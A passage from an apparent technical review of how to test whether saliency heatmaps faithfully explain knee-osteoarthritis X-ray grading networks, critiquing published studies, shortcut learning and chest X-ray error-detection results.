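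Whether a heatmap method passes can also depend on how the test is run. Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 test but passed for both chest conditions that Arun and colleagues studied. Both teams used Inception v3, but their images and standards for passing differed. The similarity measure also matters. By SSIM, Adebayo and colleagues' Grad-CAM heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as those from guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM's pass depends on using another measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ordinary correlation showed more similarity than rank correlation for the same heatmaps.

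*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also suggests that random weights may make the network respond less smoothly to its input, which adds noise to the gradients. A gradient heatmap could then change because of the noise and not because the network has lost what it learned. The outcome may also depend on how the software draws the random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes shuffling a layer's trained weights instead, which keeps the same values in a different order. A checker can run both versions and trust the result more if they match.

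Developers can also design a heatmap method to pass a randomisation test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods so that the outline of the photographed object largely disappears after randomisation. This removes a real fault, but the heatmap may still highlight the wrong area.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests whether the hottest pixels matter most to the output. Adebayo and colleagues credit Samek and colleagues, among others, with proposing tests of this kind. Software removes the hottest pixels first, a few per cent at a time, and records the network's output after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should change quickly. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the hottest pixels first. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should soon approach its original value.

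The table gives invented results for a knee with an expected grade of 2.85. The average covers the whole range from 0 to 20 per cent, and a lower average means a faster fall.

| Order of deletion | 0% deleted | 5% | 10% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This knee's heatmap | 2.85 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.13 |
| Average heatmap of other patients | 2.85 | 2.45 | 2.10 | 1.85 | 2.22 |
| Random blocks | 2.85 | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 2.68 |

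The heatmap does far better than random blocks, but the average heatmap does nearly as well, so most of that lead comes from deleting the middle of the joint. As with overlap, comparing the heatmap only with random deletion would make it look better than it is. The random deletions should also come in blocks of similar size to the hot areas, because thousands of scattered missing pixels affect a network differently from one large hole.

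The expected grade of a healthy knee has little room to fall, so the test needs a different output, such as the model's score for grade 0.

Deletion's main fault is that it produces images unlike any in the training data. The network may react to the hole itself, and its reaction depends on the filling, as with occlusion heatmaps, so it is worth running deletion with at least two fillings and reporting both results. Developers can retrain the network on images with holes, but the test then applies to the retrained network rather than the one in use. Insertion has a similar problem, since a few sharp patches on a blurred background do not look like a knee either.

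### Retraining the network and changing the method

Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different weights if they start from different random values. If both grade equally well, a checker might hope their heatmaps are similar. Arun and colleagues trained Inception v3 twice for each chest condition and compared the heatmaps by SSIM, with a pass mark of 0.5. The table combines some of their repeatability and randomisation results.

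| Method | Collapsed lung: randomisation | Collapsed lung: repeatability | Pneumonia: randomisation | Pneumonia: repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. It also had the best overlap, but it failed the randomisation test for both conditions. XRAI assigns heat to whole regions of the image, which may explain all three results. A method that mostly follows the image will give similar heatmaps for any two networks, trained or not. Repeatability is therefore evidence for a method only if the method also passes the randomisation test.

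Poor repeatability is also ambiguous because the two networks may rely on different parts of the image, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Two separately trained networks that outline collapsed lungs directly produced outputs with an SSIM of 0.98, but their training data included outlines marking the relevant area. A network trained on KL grades can use an osteophyte, the joint space or both.

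*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) also found considerable differences between the heatmaps from two trained copies of Inception v3, whichever heatmap method was used. Anyone who describes what "the model" looks at should therefore check several trained copies. Tiulpin and Saarakkala's ten-network system already includes such copies.

Comparing heatmap methods on a single network avoids differences in training. In Chapagai and colleagues' transformer, the concentration of Grad-CAM heat on the chest correlated weakly with that of LIME and SHAP across positive findings (0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP correlated more strongly with each other (0.51 to 0.62). These correlations compare summary scores, so even a high one would not mean that the heatmaps marked the same spots.

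When two methods mark different areas, one may be wrong, or they may measure different things, such as sensitivity and contribution. A majority vote among methods can't resolve the disagreement, because related methods can share a fault. For example, guided backpropagation and an edge detector would often mark the same areas. It can help to change each disputed area in the X-ray and see which change affects the model's grade.

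### Covering a sign and watching the grade

In knees, the checker knows in advance which signs ought to matter and can alter them directly. Suppose a network assigns grades 0 to 4 the invented probabilities 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.70 and 0.10. The expected grade is

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.70 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.85

The checker covers the narrowed medial joint space with a grey patch. The probabilities become 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, and the expected grade is

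0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.15

The expected grade has fallen by 0.70, and the most probable grade has changed from 3 to 2. Covering an equal area of the bone shaft lowers the expected grade by only 0.05, so the size of the patch alone does not explain the fall. The network's output for this knee depends on something in or next to the medial joint space. The fall also suggests that the network did not treat the grey patch as bone closing the gap, which could have raised the grade.

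This does not show that the network measures the width of the gap, because the patch also hides the joint surfaces and perhaps some whitened bone. The shaft is also a weak control because it is fairly uniform, so a grey patch changes it little. The lateral joint space is a better control because it has similar edges and contrast.

To test the heatmap, the checker covers several areas of equal size and compares each area's effect on the model's output with its heat. The figures below are again invented, and the heatmap is the clipped one for the expected grade.

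| Covered area | Share of heat | Change in expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Medial joint space | 40% | −0.70 |
| Medial edge of shin bone | 25% | −0.10 |
| Lateral joint space | 0% | +0.30 |
| Bone shaft | 1% | −0.05 |

The heatmap is right about the medial joint space, but it shows no heat over the lateral joint space, even though covering that area raises the grade. This is because clipping removed the negative values, which represent evidence against disease. The unclipped heatmap should be negative over the lateral joint space.

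The medial edge of the shin bone is hot on the heatmap, but covering it has little effect on the grade. The heatmap may be wrong, or the network may treat the osteophyte there and the narrowing as substitutes, so that either one is enough for a high grade. To test this, the checker should cover both at once. If the grade then falls by 1.20, well over the 0.80 total of the separate effects, the osteophyte matters more than covering it alone suggests. A single knee may not be typical, so the checker should report the average effect over many knees, with an interval calculated by patient, as for overlap.

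### Replacing the patch with a plausible knee

No training image contained a grey rectangle over the joint, so the network may respond to the rectangle in a way that has nothing to do with osteoarthritis. Placing a control rectangle elsewhere only partly addresses this problem, because a rectangle on the joint may be more disruptive than one on the bone shaft.

Inpainting uses a program trained on many knee X-rays to fill the rectangle with plausible image content that matches the surroundings. It can replace an osteophyte with a smooth bone corner and soft tissue beside it. But if the program was also trained on diseased knees, it may redraw the osteophyte to match the rest of the joint. The grade would then stay the same even if the network relied on osteophytes. Training the program only on healthy knees makes this less likely.

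Joint-space width is harder to edit, because widening the gap means moving a bone. This calls for a counterfactual image, which shows the same knee as it might look with one thing changed. Wang, Ru and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation*, generated counterfactual knees between neighbouring KL grades, using data from 8,833 OAI and 5,946 MOST cases. Their software compresses an X-ray into a short numerical code and alters the code in 1,000 small steps. Apart from some random noise, each step follows the direction

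step = (1 − λ) × (towards realistic knees) + λ × (towards the target grade)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A fixed grading network supplies the direction towards the target grade. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic X-rays, supplies the other direction and then cleans up the result. Without the cleaning, the generated grade 3 knees were more than three times as far from real ones on a statistical measure of distance (31.9 against 9.2).

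In the examples, changing a knee from grade 2 to grade 3 narrowed the joint space, and changing one from grade 3 to grade 2 removed osteophytes. Both are changes a checker would hope to see. However, Wang and colleagues accepted a generated image in these comparisons only if the fixed network assigned it the intended grade with a confidence above 0.95. Because the images were selected for their change of grade, only the visible changes are evidence about the network. Wang and colleagues also warn that a generated change might be imperceptible noise that exploits a weakness in the classifier.

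Adding the generated knee images to the training data improved accuracy on real images. A vision transformer's accuracy in telling grade 1 from grade 2 in the OAI rose from 71.3 to 74.5 per cent. The edits evidently carried information about the grade, though not necessarily through the signs a radiologist would see.

For a faithfulness test, the checker should tell the editing software which sign to change, rather than which grade to produce. The software then widens the joint space or removes an osteophyte without access to the network under test, and the checker records how the network responds to the edited image. This avoids steering the edit towards the network's weaknesses, but the edit may still change more than intended.

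Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen in *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*. They trained two generators on 5,556 real X-rays. When they varied one of the 50 numbers that control an image, the notch between the knobs of the thigh bone and the shape of the lateral shin bone changed together. Such side effects can occur even when the images look realistic. Fifteen specialists who looked at 30 real and 30 generated knees told them apart with only 61 per cent accuracy.

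Widening one compartment can also tilt the bones, change the opposite compartment or shift the joint within the crop. Any edit may leave fine texture from the generator that a network can detect even if a person can't. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes software that restricts changes to a chosen region in everyday scenes. This restriction suits edits to an osteophyte better than edits to a joint space.

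A reader who does not know which images are edited should assign OARSI grades to both versions of each knee, and only the grade at the targeted site should differ. The checker should also make a sham edit by passing the knee through the same software without altering the sign. If the real edit lowers the model's expected grade by 0.80 and the sham edit lowers it by 0.10, the sign accounts for about 0.70.

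Simulated knees make it easier to change one feature at a time. *PSSF* (2026) builds artificial X-rays from a geometric model with separate settings for medial and lateral joint-space width, osteophyte number and size, sclerosis and leg alignment, so a checker could vary the medial gap and hold everything else constant. However, the simulated knees correspond only to grades 0 to 2, and they may differ from the real X-rays a network was trained on as much as an image with a grey patch does.

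If a network receives measurements as well as the image, researchers can also test it by changing the measurements. Irfan and colleagues set the joint-space measurements in their combined network to zero, without retraining it or changing the X-ray. The share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88 per cent to none, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76 to 19 per cent. The early grades were unaffected. Because the measurements had been standardised, zero represented a roughly average knee, not a missing value. For the severe grades, the network therefore received a roughly average joint-space measurement with an image of a narrow joint space.

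The choice of replacement mattered here too. Zeroing the joint-space measurements lowered the weighted kappa by 0.10, while shuffling them between knees lowered it by 0.26. Both results show that the network relies on these measurements. Removing the osteophyte measurements changed kappa by less than 0.01, but the osteophytes were visible in the X-ray, so the network may still have used them.

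## What studies of knee X-rays have found

Most published evidence on knee heatmaps consists of a few pictures that the developers chose and described. Fewer studies compared heatmaps with OARSI grades, radiologists' ratings or a radiologist's outlines. Describing chosen pictures is the weakest of these checks because it is the least likely to expose a poor heatmap.

### Pictures that the developers chose

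Teoh and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2023 and found that researchers mostly judged explanations by eye. Teoh and colleagues praised one study for asking medical experts to check its heatmaps, but that study used MRI scans. Their table of heatmap findings includes at least five X-ray studies that presented heatmaps without interpreting them. The images also come from a narrow range of sources, since 38 of the 61 studies in the review used OAI data.

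Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 32,116 OAI X-rays, and it graded 71 per cent of 4,090 test images correctly. The heatmaps marked sites where osteophytes form, which Thomas and colleagues took as a sign that the network used clinically relevant information. The accuracy figure is precise because the test set was large, but it doesn't measure how often the heatmaps highlighted an osteophyte.

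Norman and colleagues (2019), whose study is also in Teoh and colleagues' table, found that heatmaps highlighted osteophytes in mild disease and the narrowed joint space in severe disease. In a knee with moderate disease that their network misgraded, the heatmap highlighted a screw. Most knees don't have a screw, so, as with the implant in Olsson and colleagues' example, a tendency to highlight the middle of every image would not explain this result. The heatmap method might explain it, though, because a screw has very sharp edges and some gradient methods highlight sharp edges even in an untrained network.

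Heatmaps in more than one study have also marked the tibial spines. Tiulpin, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict how the KL grade would change over five years, and its heatmaps consistently marked the spines. Some of Chang and Lombaert's heatmaps did too. The spines may carry information about the disease, but they are also in the middle of the joint, where a heatmap averaged over other patients may be just as hot.

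Developers often print an older network's heatmap beside their own to show an improvement. In an example that Teoh and colleagues reproduce from Tiulpin and colleagues, a standard network's heatmap highlighted the centre of the joint, while the new network's highlighted osteophytes. Both networks were about 67 per cent accurate, and in the pictured examples both gave grade 2 the highest probability (0.49 and 0.56) and grade 1 a probability of 0.43. The new heatmap looks more anatomical, but its network graded no better, and the pictures can't show which heatmap more accurately reflects how its network graded the X-ray.

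Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AGE-Net*, call their heatmaps qualitative evidence, not proof of how the network works. Raza and colleagues write that heatmaps do not establish causal reasoning. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Kellgren–Lawrence grading of knee osteoarthritis*, are less cautious and list heatmaps that match clinically relevant regions among their four contributions. Their software first crops each X-ray to the joint and removes labels and other markings, so the heatmaps could not have highlighted a letter marking the left or right knee, whatever the network had learned.

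### An uncropped image

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Can Additional Patient Information Improve the Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning*, used images covering 280 by 224 millimetres, about three times the area of a 140-millimetre square crop. They trained their network on 3,464 hospital X-rays and tested it on 516. On images this large, a heatmap can easily highlight areas outside the joint, so one that highlights the joint is more meaningful than it would be on a tight crop.

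The study's example heatmaps cover all five grades. They highlighted the joint for grades 0, 3 and 4. The grade 1 heatmap highlighted only the lateral side, and the grade 2 heatmap missed the joint. The network had graded every pictured knee correctly, so checking the grades alone would not have revealed a problem.

In many studies, heat in the wrong place could be a fault of the heatmap method. That is less likely here because of how the network computes its scores. Its last block produces one grid of values for each grade, and the heatmap is that grid with the negative values set to zero. Log-sum-exp pooling then turns the grid into a score. Its basic form is:

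z_c = log Σᵢ exp(A_c(i))

where A_c(i) is the value for grade c at position i. The gradient shows how strongly each position affects the score:

∂z_c/∂A_c(i) = exp(A_c(i)) / Σⱼ exp(A_c(j))

Suppose a grid has one cell with a value of 4 and three with a value of 1. The hottest cell then has 87 per cent of the influence on the score, compared with 25 per cent under average pooling. If the hottest cells lie outside the joint, the score depends mostly on areas outside it, although surrounding pixels also feed into each cell.

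It is unclear what the network used to identify grade 2, which was also the grade it recognised worst. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.69 for grade 2 and 0.96 for grade 4, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues then gave a second network the image-based probabilities together with each patient's age, sex, body mass index and history of diabetes and high blood pressure. This improved the results for grades 0, 1 and 2, raising the AUC for grade 2 to 0.75, but not for grades 3 and 4.

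Facts about the patient therefore help most when the joint shows little disease. An uncropped X-ray gives hints of some of these facts. For example, the thickness of the soft tissue varies with body weight. The first network may have used such a hint for the grade 2 knee. To find out, a checker could cover the joint and the soft tissue in turn on X-rays of many grade 2 knees. There are too few published examples to show even how often the heatmap highlights areas outside the joint.

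### Pictures set against OARSI grades

Chang and Lombaert compared their heatmaps with a reference that lists the sites of disease. Their network receives only the 41 ten-millimetre squares along the joint line. It converts each square into 128 numbers and gives it an attention weight, and the 41 weights add up to one. It then uses the weighted sum of the squares' numbers to determine the grade.

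On 1,790 OAI test knees, the network's grades had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.807 with the human grades. A ResNet-34 trained on one large crop reached 0.781, and a version of Tiulpin and colleagues' two-patch network reached 0.772. All three figures may be too high, because Chang and Lombaert divided the data by knee and not by patient. Nearly every participant contributed both knees, and 60 per cent of the knees went into the training set, so for about 60 per cent of the test knees, the same patient's other knee would have been in the training set.

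To make a heatmap, the software applies Grad-CAM and four related methods to each square, puts their results on a common scale and averages them. It multiplies each average by the square's attention weight, pastes it back in position and adds up the heat where squares overlap:

heatmap(x) = Σₖ αₖ Mₖ(x)

Here αₖ is the attention weight of square k, and Mₖ(x) is its averaged heat at point x.

Chang and Lombaert show one knee for each KL grade. The table gives their descriptions of the three with definite disease.

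| KL grade | Signs according to the OARSI grades | Where they saw heat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Osteophytes on both edges of the shin bone, medial narrowing | Medial osteophyte, with some heat on the lateral side |
| 3 | Multiple osteophytes, medial narrowing | Narrowed medial joint space and nearby osteophytes |
| 4 | Severe disease on the lateral side | Narrowed joint space and nearby osteophytes |

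The grade 4 knee is the most useful example because a heatmap that was always hottest on the medial side would have highlighted the wrong side. But the older two-patch network also highlighted the correct side in these examples. The claimed advantage of the new heatmaps is precision, which Chang and Lombaert judged by eye on five knees without measuring overlap.

### What restricting the input does to the heatmap

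Some of that precision comes from the design, which confines the heat to the 41 squares, apart from slight blurring at their edges. Even without overlap, the squares would cover only 4,100 square millimetres, or 21 per cent of a 140-millimetre crop. If the checker used that whole area as the reference region, all the heat would lie inside it and enrichment would be at least 1 / 0.21 = 4.8. A network with random weights would get the same score.

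The pattern within the joint line can also come partly from how the squares overlap. Suppose every square had the same attention weight and uniform heat. Where the joint space is 4 millimetres wide, a square centred on the thigh bone and the one opposite it on the shin bone overlap in a strip 6 millimetres high, where the heat is doubled. Where the joint space has narrowed to 1 millimetre, the strip is 9 millimetres high. The narrowed compartment would therefore have a thicker hot band, even though all the squares had equal weight.

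The software puts the heat within each square on a common scale, so differences in brightness between squares come mostly from the attention weights. A square with a high weight counts for a lot in the combined numbers, but it may have raised or lowered the grade. The weights are also the same whichever grade the checker wants to explain.

A checker can use two controls that suit this design:

- **Equal weights.** Redraw the heatmap with a weight of 1/41 for every square. Whatever pattern remains comes from the geometry and from the heat within the squares.
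- **Other patients' weights.** Each of the 41 points marks the same anatomical site on every knee, so the checker can average each point's weight over other patients and redraw the heatmap with those averages. If the knee's own weights match its OARSI grades no better, the heatmap shows where this network usually puts its weight and little about the knee itself.

Chang and Lombaert also trained a version of the network that weights all squares equally, and its kappa was 0.788. Learned weights raised kappa by only 0.019, so most of the grading performance did not depend on weighting some squares more than others.

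Restricting the network's input is better evidence about the anatomy than the heatmaps are. Chang and Lombaert trained a network on the joint line alone, and it still graded about as well as a ResNet-34 given a much larger area of the image. The joint line therefore contains enough information for a kappa of about 0.8, and this network can't have used a left/right letter in the corner of the film.

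This doesn't show that a network with a wider view relies on the joint line, or that the rest of the image is useless. Li and colleagues trained a standard ConvNeXt network on whole OAI knee images and got a kappa of 0.86. Their network was much larger and used a different split of the data, so it's unclear whether the wider view explains the difference. Restricting the input also doesn't rule out shortcuts inside the squares, because the beam angle and exposure settings still affect that part of the image.

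In 2026, Hsieh, Chang and Lombaert extended the network to output OARSI grades as well as a KL grade (*Anatomically-Guided Patches for Joint KL and OARSI Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis*). The kappa for KL grades was 0.808, almost the same as before. They describe the heatmaps as more localised, but their two-page paper has no overlap figures, and the input is still squares along the joint line.

### Ratings by two radiologists

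Raza and colleagues gave their network the whole knee X-ray, so its heatmaps could highlight areas outside the joint. Two radiologists, with 8 and 11 years of experience after certification, rated heatmaps for 150 test images, 30 from each KL grade. For each heatmap, they independently judged whether the highlighted area overlapped the joint, was anatomically plausible and was relevant to the grade. They settled disagreements by discussion, and a senior colleague decided any that remained.

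| Heatmap | On the joint | Clinically relevant | Kappa between radiologists | Pointing-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Attention weights | 84.7% | 78.0% | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Converted to counts, 132 of the 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps were on the joint, and the radiologists judged 124 relevant. If all the relevant heatmaps were on the joint, the radiologists judged 94 per cent of those on the joint relevant (124 of 132). The same calculation for attention weights gives 92 per cent (117 of 127). Either nearly all the heatmaps on the joint marked the right signs, or the radiologists judged them relevant just for being on the joint. Control maps would have distinguished between these explanations, but the study reports none.

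The sample also made it easier for the heatmaps to pass. Thirty of the knees were grade 0 and had no definite sign for a heatmap to highlight, and the article does not explain what counted as relevant for them. The network's average accuracy per grade was 93 per cent, so it would have misgraded only about 11 of the 150 images. The results therefore give little idea of what the heatmaps look like when the network is wrong.

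The pointing-game scores are even harder to interpret because Raza and colleagues do not describe a reference region. The only region they define is a fixed box in the middle of the image, drawn for illustration, that covers 70 per cent of the image's width and 40 per cent of its height. If that box was the target, always pointing at the centre of the image would have scored 1.00, higher than both methods.

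A more basic reason for caution is that the published article still contains what appear to be drafting instructions. One, immediately after the figures for clinical relevance and kappa, is that without an expert review "these results must remain unfilled". Another, in the section on external validation, covers what to write if no suitable dataset can be found. The researchers may have carried out both the expert review and the external validation and forgotten to delete the instructions. But the instructions show that a version of the text around the results allowed for there being none, and a reader can't tell from the article how the numbers got there.

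The accuracy figures add to the doubt. Raza and colleagues report 91 per cent for an ordinary ResNet50, whereas Chang and Lombaert's ResNet-34 reached 65 per cent. Both used OAI images, and differences in network size and image selection seem unlikely to account for a gap that large. Until Raza and colleagues correct the article or release the individual ratings, the 82.7 per cent should count for very little, even though it comes from the largest sample of rated knee heatmaps among these studies.

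### Overlap with a radiologist's outlines

Li and colleagues trained their network, AGE-Net, on OAI X-rays and kept each patient's images in a single subset. Its kappa was 0.90 on the OAI test set and 0.86 on 3,922 knees from NHANES III, an American health survey. A radiologist from a Beijing hospital outlined the relevant regions on some knees, and the team measured how much the outlines overlapped with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

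The paper does not state how many knees were used. The caption gives individual results for four pairs of outline and heatmap, and the pair numbers go up to at least 6.

| Pair | IoU | Dice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 100% |
| 4 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 100% |
| 5 (highest IoU) | 0.285 | 0.444 | Not given | Not given |
| 6 | 0.271 | 0.426 | 44.5% | Not given |

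The median recall was 51 per cent, so in half of the knees the heatmap covered about half of the outlined area or less.

Some of the missing values follow from the published ones, because the measures are related:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

For pair 6, this gives a recall of 41 per cent, which is below the median and means the heatmap missed more than half of what the radiologist had outlined. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the pair as a strong result. The highlighted area was 92 per cent as large as the outlined one, so the overlap was low because the heat was partly in a different place, not because the areas differed in size.

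Pairs 3 and 4 have perfect recall, which the caption describes as complete coverage of the important regions. When recall is 100 per cent, IoU equals precision. No pair had an IoU above 0.285, so at most 28.5 per cent of the highlighted area in these two knees was inside the outline. The highlighted area was therefore at least 3.5 times as large as the outlined area, and highlighting that widespread can cover a small region without pinpointing it.

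According to the caption, the extra heat may mark disease that the radiologist did not outline. That is possible, and a second radiologist could have tested it by outlining the same knees without seeing the heatmaps. Without such a test, heat outside the outline can't count against the heatmap, even though heat inside it counts as a success.

An IoU of 0.285 may not be poor for a coarse heatmap and a small lesion. Judging it requires knowing what the average heatmap from other patients would have scored on the same knee, which Li and colleagues do not report. They also do not report the threshold for highlighting, how they chose the knees, or whether the radiologist had seen the heatmaps. With so few knees and one person's outlines, the study is best treated as a demonstration of how to measure overlap, not as an estimate of overlap for AGE-Net, let alone for knee networks in general.

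### How much the evidence supports

The four main studies differ in whether the heat could have fallen outside the joint, what the researchers compared the heatmaps with, and how many heatmaps they checked.

| Study | Could the heat miss the joint? | Reference | Heatmaps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, easily | Position of the joint, by eye | Examples for five grades |
| Chang and Lombaert | No | OARSI grades, by eye | 5 |
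| Raza and colleagues | Yes | Two radiologists' ratings | 150 for each method |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | One radiologist's outlines | Number not stated, at least 6 |

The best-supported claim is that heat often lies on or near the joint, at least in knees with moderate or severe disease. Kim and colleagues' examples are stronger evidence for this than tightly cropped images, because they show enough of the area around the joint for heat to fall outside it, as it did in one example. The only available percentage for how often heat falls on or near the joint comes from Raza and colleagues, and it is not reliable.

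There is much weaker evidence that heatmaps highlight the particular osteophyte or narrowed compartment in a given knee. That evidence is mainly Chang and Lombaert's descriptions of a few examples. The overlap measured in Li and colleagues' study was partial at best. None of the four studies compared its heatmaps with control maps, so their results cannot separate the effect of the individual knee from that of the joint's usual position.

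The evidence for early disease is even thinner, and some of it is unfavourable. Kim and colleagues' heatmap did not highlight the joint at grade 2, the first grade that counts as osteoarthritis. A developer who uses heatmaps to support a claim about early diagnosis should therefore report grades 1 and 2 separately, with enough knees to show how often the heatmap misses the joint.

These studies also provide little evidence of faithfulness. None of them tested whether altering the highlighted area changed the grade. Kim and colleagues' design gives some assurance because the network computes each score directly from the grid shown in the heatmap, and Chang and Lombaert's design guarantees that the grade depends on the joint line. In both cases the assurance comes from the network's design, so a checker could get it without looking at the heatmaps.

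## Why overlap can reassure or alarm wrongly

Even if a heatmap is faithful, its overlap with the reference region can mislead readers about the model. High overlap can be wrongly reassuring, because the heatmap shows where the model used information but not what it used there. Low overlap can be a false alarm if the reference region leaves out something useful.

### Different reasons in the same pixels

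The pixels along the medial joint line show the fine texture of the bone below, as well as a narrowed gap and whitened bone. Their brightness also depends on the exposure, the amount of radiation the machine sent through the knee. A network can use any of these to predict a KL grade. Bone texture may reflect the disease, but it may also reflect the patient's age. Exposure has nothing to do with the knee, so it predicts the grade only if clinics with different settings also see patients with more or less severe disease.

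Grad-CAM cannot separate these because it adds up the contributions of all channels at each position. The invented example below is simpler than a real network because each channel responds to a single feature.

| Contribution at the medial edge | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Whitened bone | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exposure | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Heat | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two heatmaps are equally hot at the medial edge, but only network A is likely to work at a hospital with different X-ray settings. A grid finer than the usual 20-millimetre cells wouldn't help distinguish the two networks, because exposure affects the same pixels that show the joint gap.

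*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcuts that researchers have found in medical images. Some are easy to see, such as chest drains, surgical skin markings and the letters that mark the side of the body. Others are differences between hospitals or scanner manufacturers, or traces of the patient's age, sex or race that a person may not notice. A heatmap can expose a letter because the letter has its own place in the image, but a difference between scanners may affect every pixel, including those on the joint.

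### Beans, beer and the clinic of origin

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how much a network can predict from such patterns in knee X-rays. They trained ResNet18 networks, a small standard design, on OAI images to predict which participants avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. An AUC of 0.73 means that, given one person who avoided beer and one who did not, the network would score the first higher 73 per cent of the time.

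Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the networks learned from more than 25,000 X-rays. The researchers attribute the result to confounding, in which a third variable is related to both the image and the diet. They ruled out "mere chance" and the idea that knees contain hidden information about diet.

The clinic where an X-ray was taken is one likely shortcut. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 to identify the clinical centre that had taken an OAI X-ray, and it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. Guessing among four centres of equal size would be right 25 per cent of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed significantly between the centres, so a network that can identify the centre has some information about the patient.

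A small invented example shows how far this can go. Two clinics each have 1,000 participants, of whom 300 avoid beans at clinic A and 600 at clinic B. A network that recognises the clinic and nothing else gives everyone at clinic B the higher score. Of the 900 people who avoid beans, 67 per cent are at clinic B, compared with 36 per cent of the 1,100 who eat them. Counting ties as half, the AUC is:

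(1 + 0.67 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.65

This is slightly better than the real result for beans, and the network has used no information about the knee. The arithmetic is the same if 300 people at clinic A and 600 at clinic B have osteoarthritis. A developer can check how well this shortcut would work by tabulating the KL grades by clinic before training.

Hill and colleagues concluded that preprocessing could not simply remove or adjust the image features behind these predictions. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, reports that attempts to eliminate biases such as differences in X-ray equipment and site markers were only marginally successful. When the researchers blocked one pattern, the networks learned another. Hill adds that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. For KL grading in the OAI, the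 year could be a useful shortcut, because the same participants returned for up to eight years and some of their knees got worse.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the study's heatmaps "spurious". No part of a knee X-ray is a sign of avoiding beans, so a heatmap for this prediction has no correct region to highlight. If it highlighted the joint space, it would look as anatomically plausible as a good heatmap for a KL grade.

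As a control, a checker can train a second network with the same design to identify the clinic from the same X-rays, then measure how well its heatmaps overlap with the reference regions. If they overlap as well as the grading network's heatmaps do, the overlap is no evidence that the grading network uses signs of osteoarthritis. The comparison requires one extra training run but no new labels, since the data files already record the clinic.

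Many KL networks agree with human grades too closely to be mainly recognising clinics, and the signs of severe disease are hard to miss. But a shortcut can do harm even when a network also uses those signs, because it can change the grade of borderline knees, which are common in grades 1 and 2.

### A large test on chest X-rays

If overlap were a good reason to trust an individual output, correct outputs should have better-placed heatmaps than wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on a larger scale than any knee study. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The 25,554 test X-rays gave 303,768 decisions per model, each on whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart.

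Between 47 and 66 per cent of the models' positive findings were false, depending on the model and the site. For each finding, Chapagai and colleagues calculated the heatmap's enrichment in the chest, where 1 means the heat is evenly spread. They had set out three hypotheses in advance, including that false positives would have less concentrated heat and that enrichment would improve error detection at new hospitals.

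The table gives the results for the convolutional network's positive findings. The first two columns of figures are AUCs for telling correct findings from false ones (0.5 is chance). Confidence is how far the model's output was from its decision threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the model's consistency between an X-ray and its mirror image.

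| Site | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At the training hospital and at Stanford, enrichment was no better than chance. The transformer did little better, with 0.524, 0.536 and 0.522 at the three sites. Across both models, the highest upper confidence limit was a gain of just over 0.010, so the study rules out an improvement above 0.011 for a detector calibrated at the training hospital.

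A confident false positive results from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. The convolutional network's positive findings had a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether they were right or wrong.

Hanoi was the exception, because adding enrichment made the error detector less able to find errors there. At the training hospital, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, so the detector gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so that weight had the wrong sign. LIME and SHAP heatmaps shifted in the same direction, so the problem was not specific to Grad-CAM.

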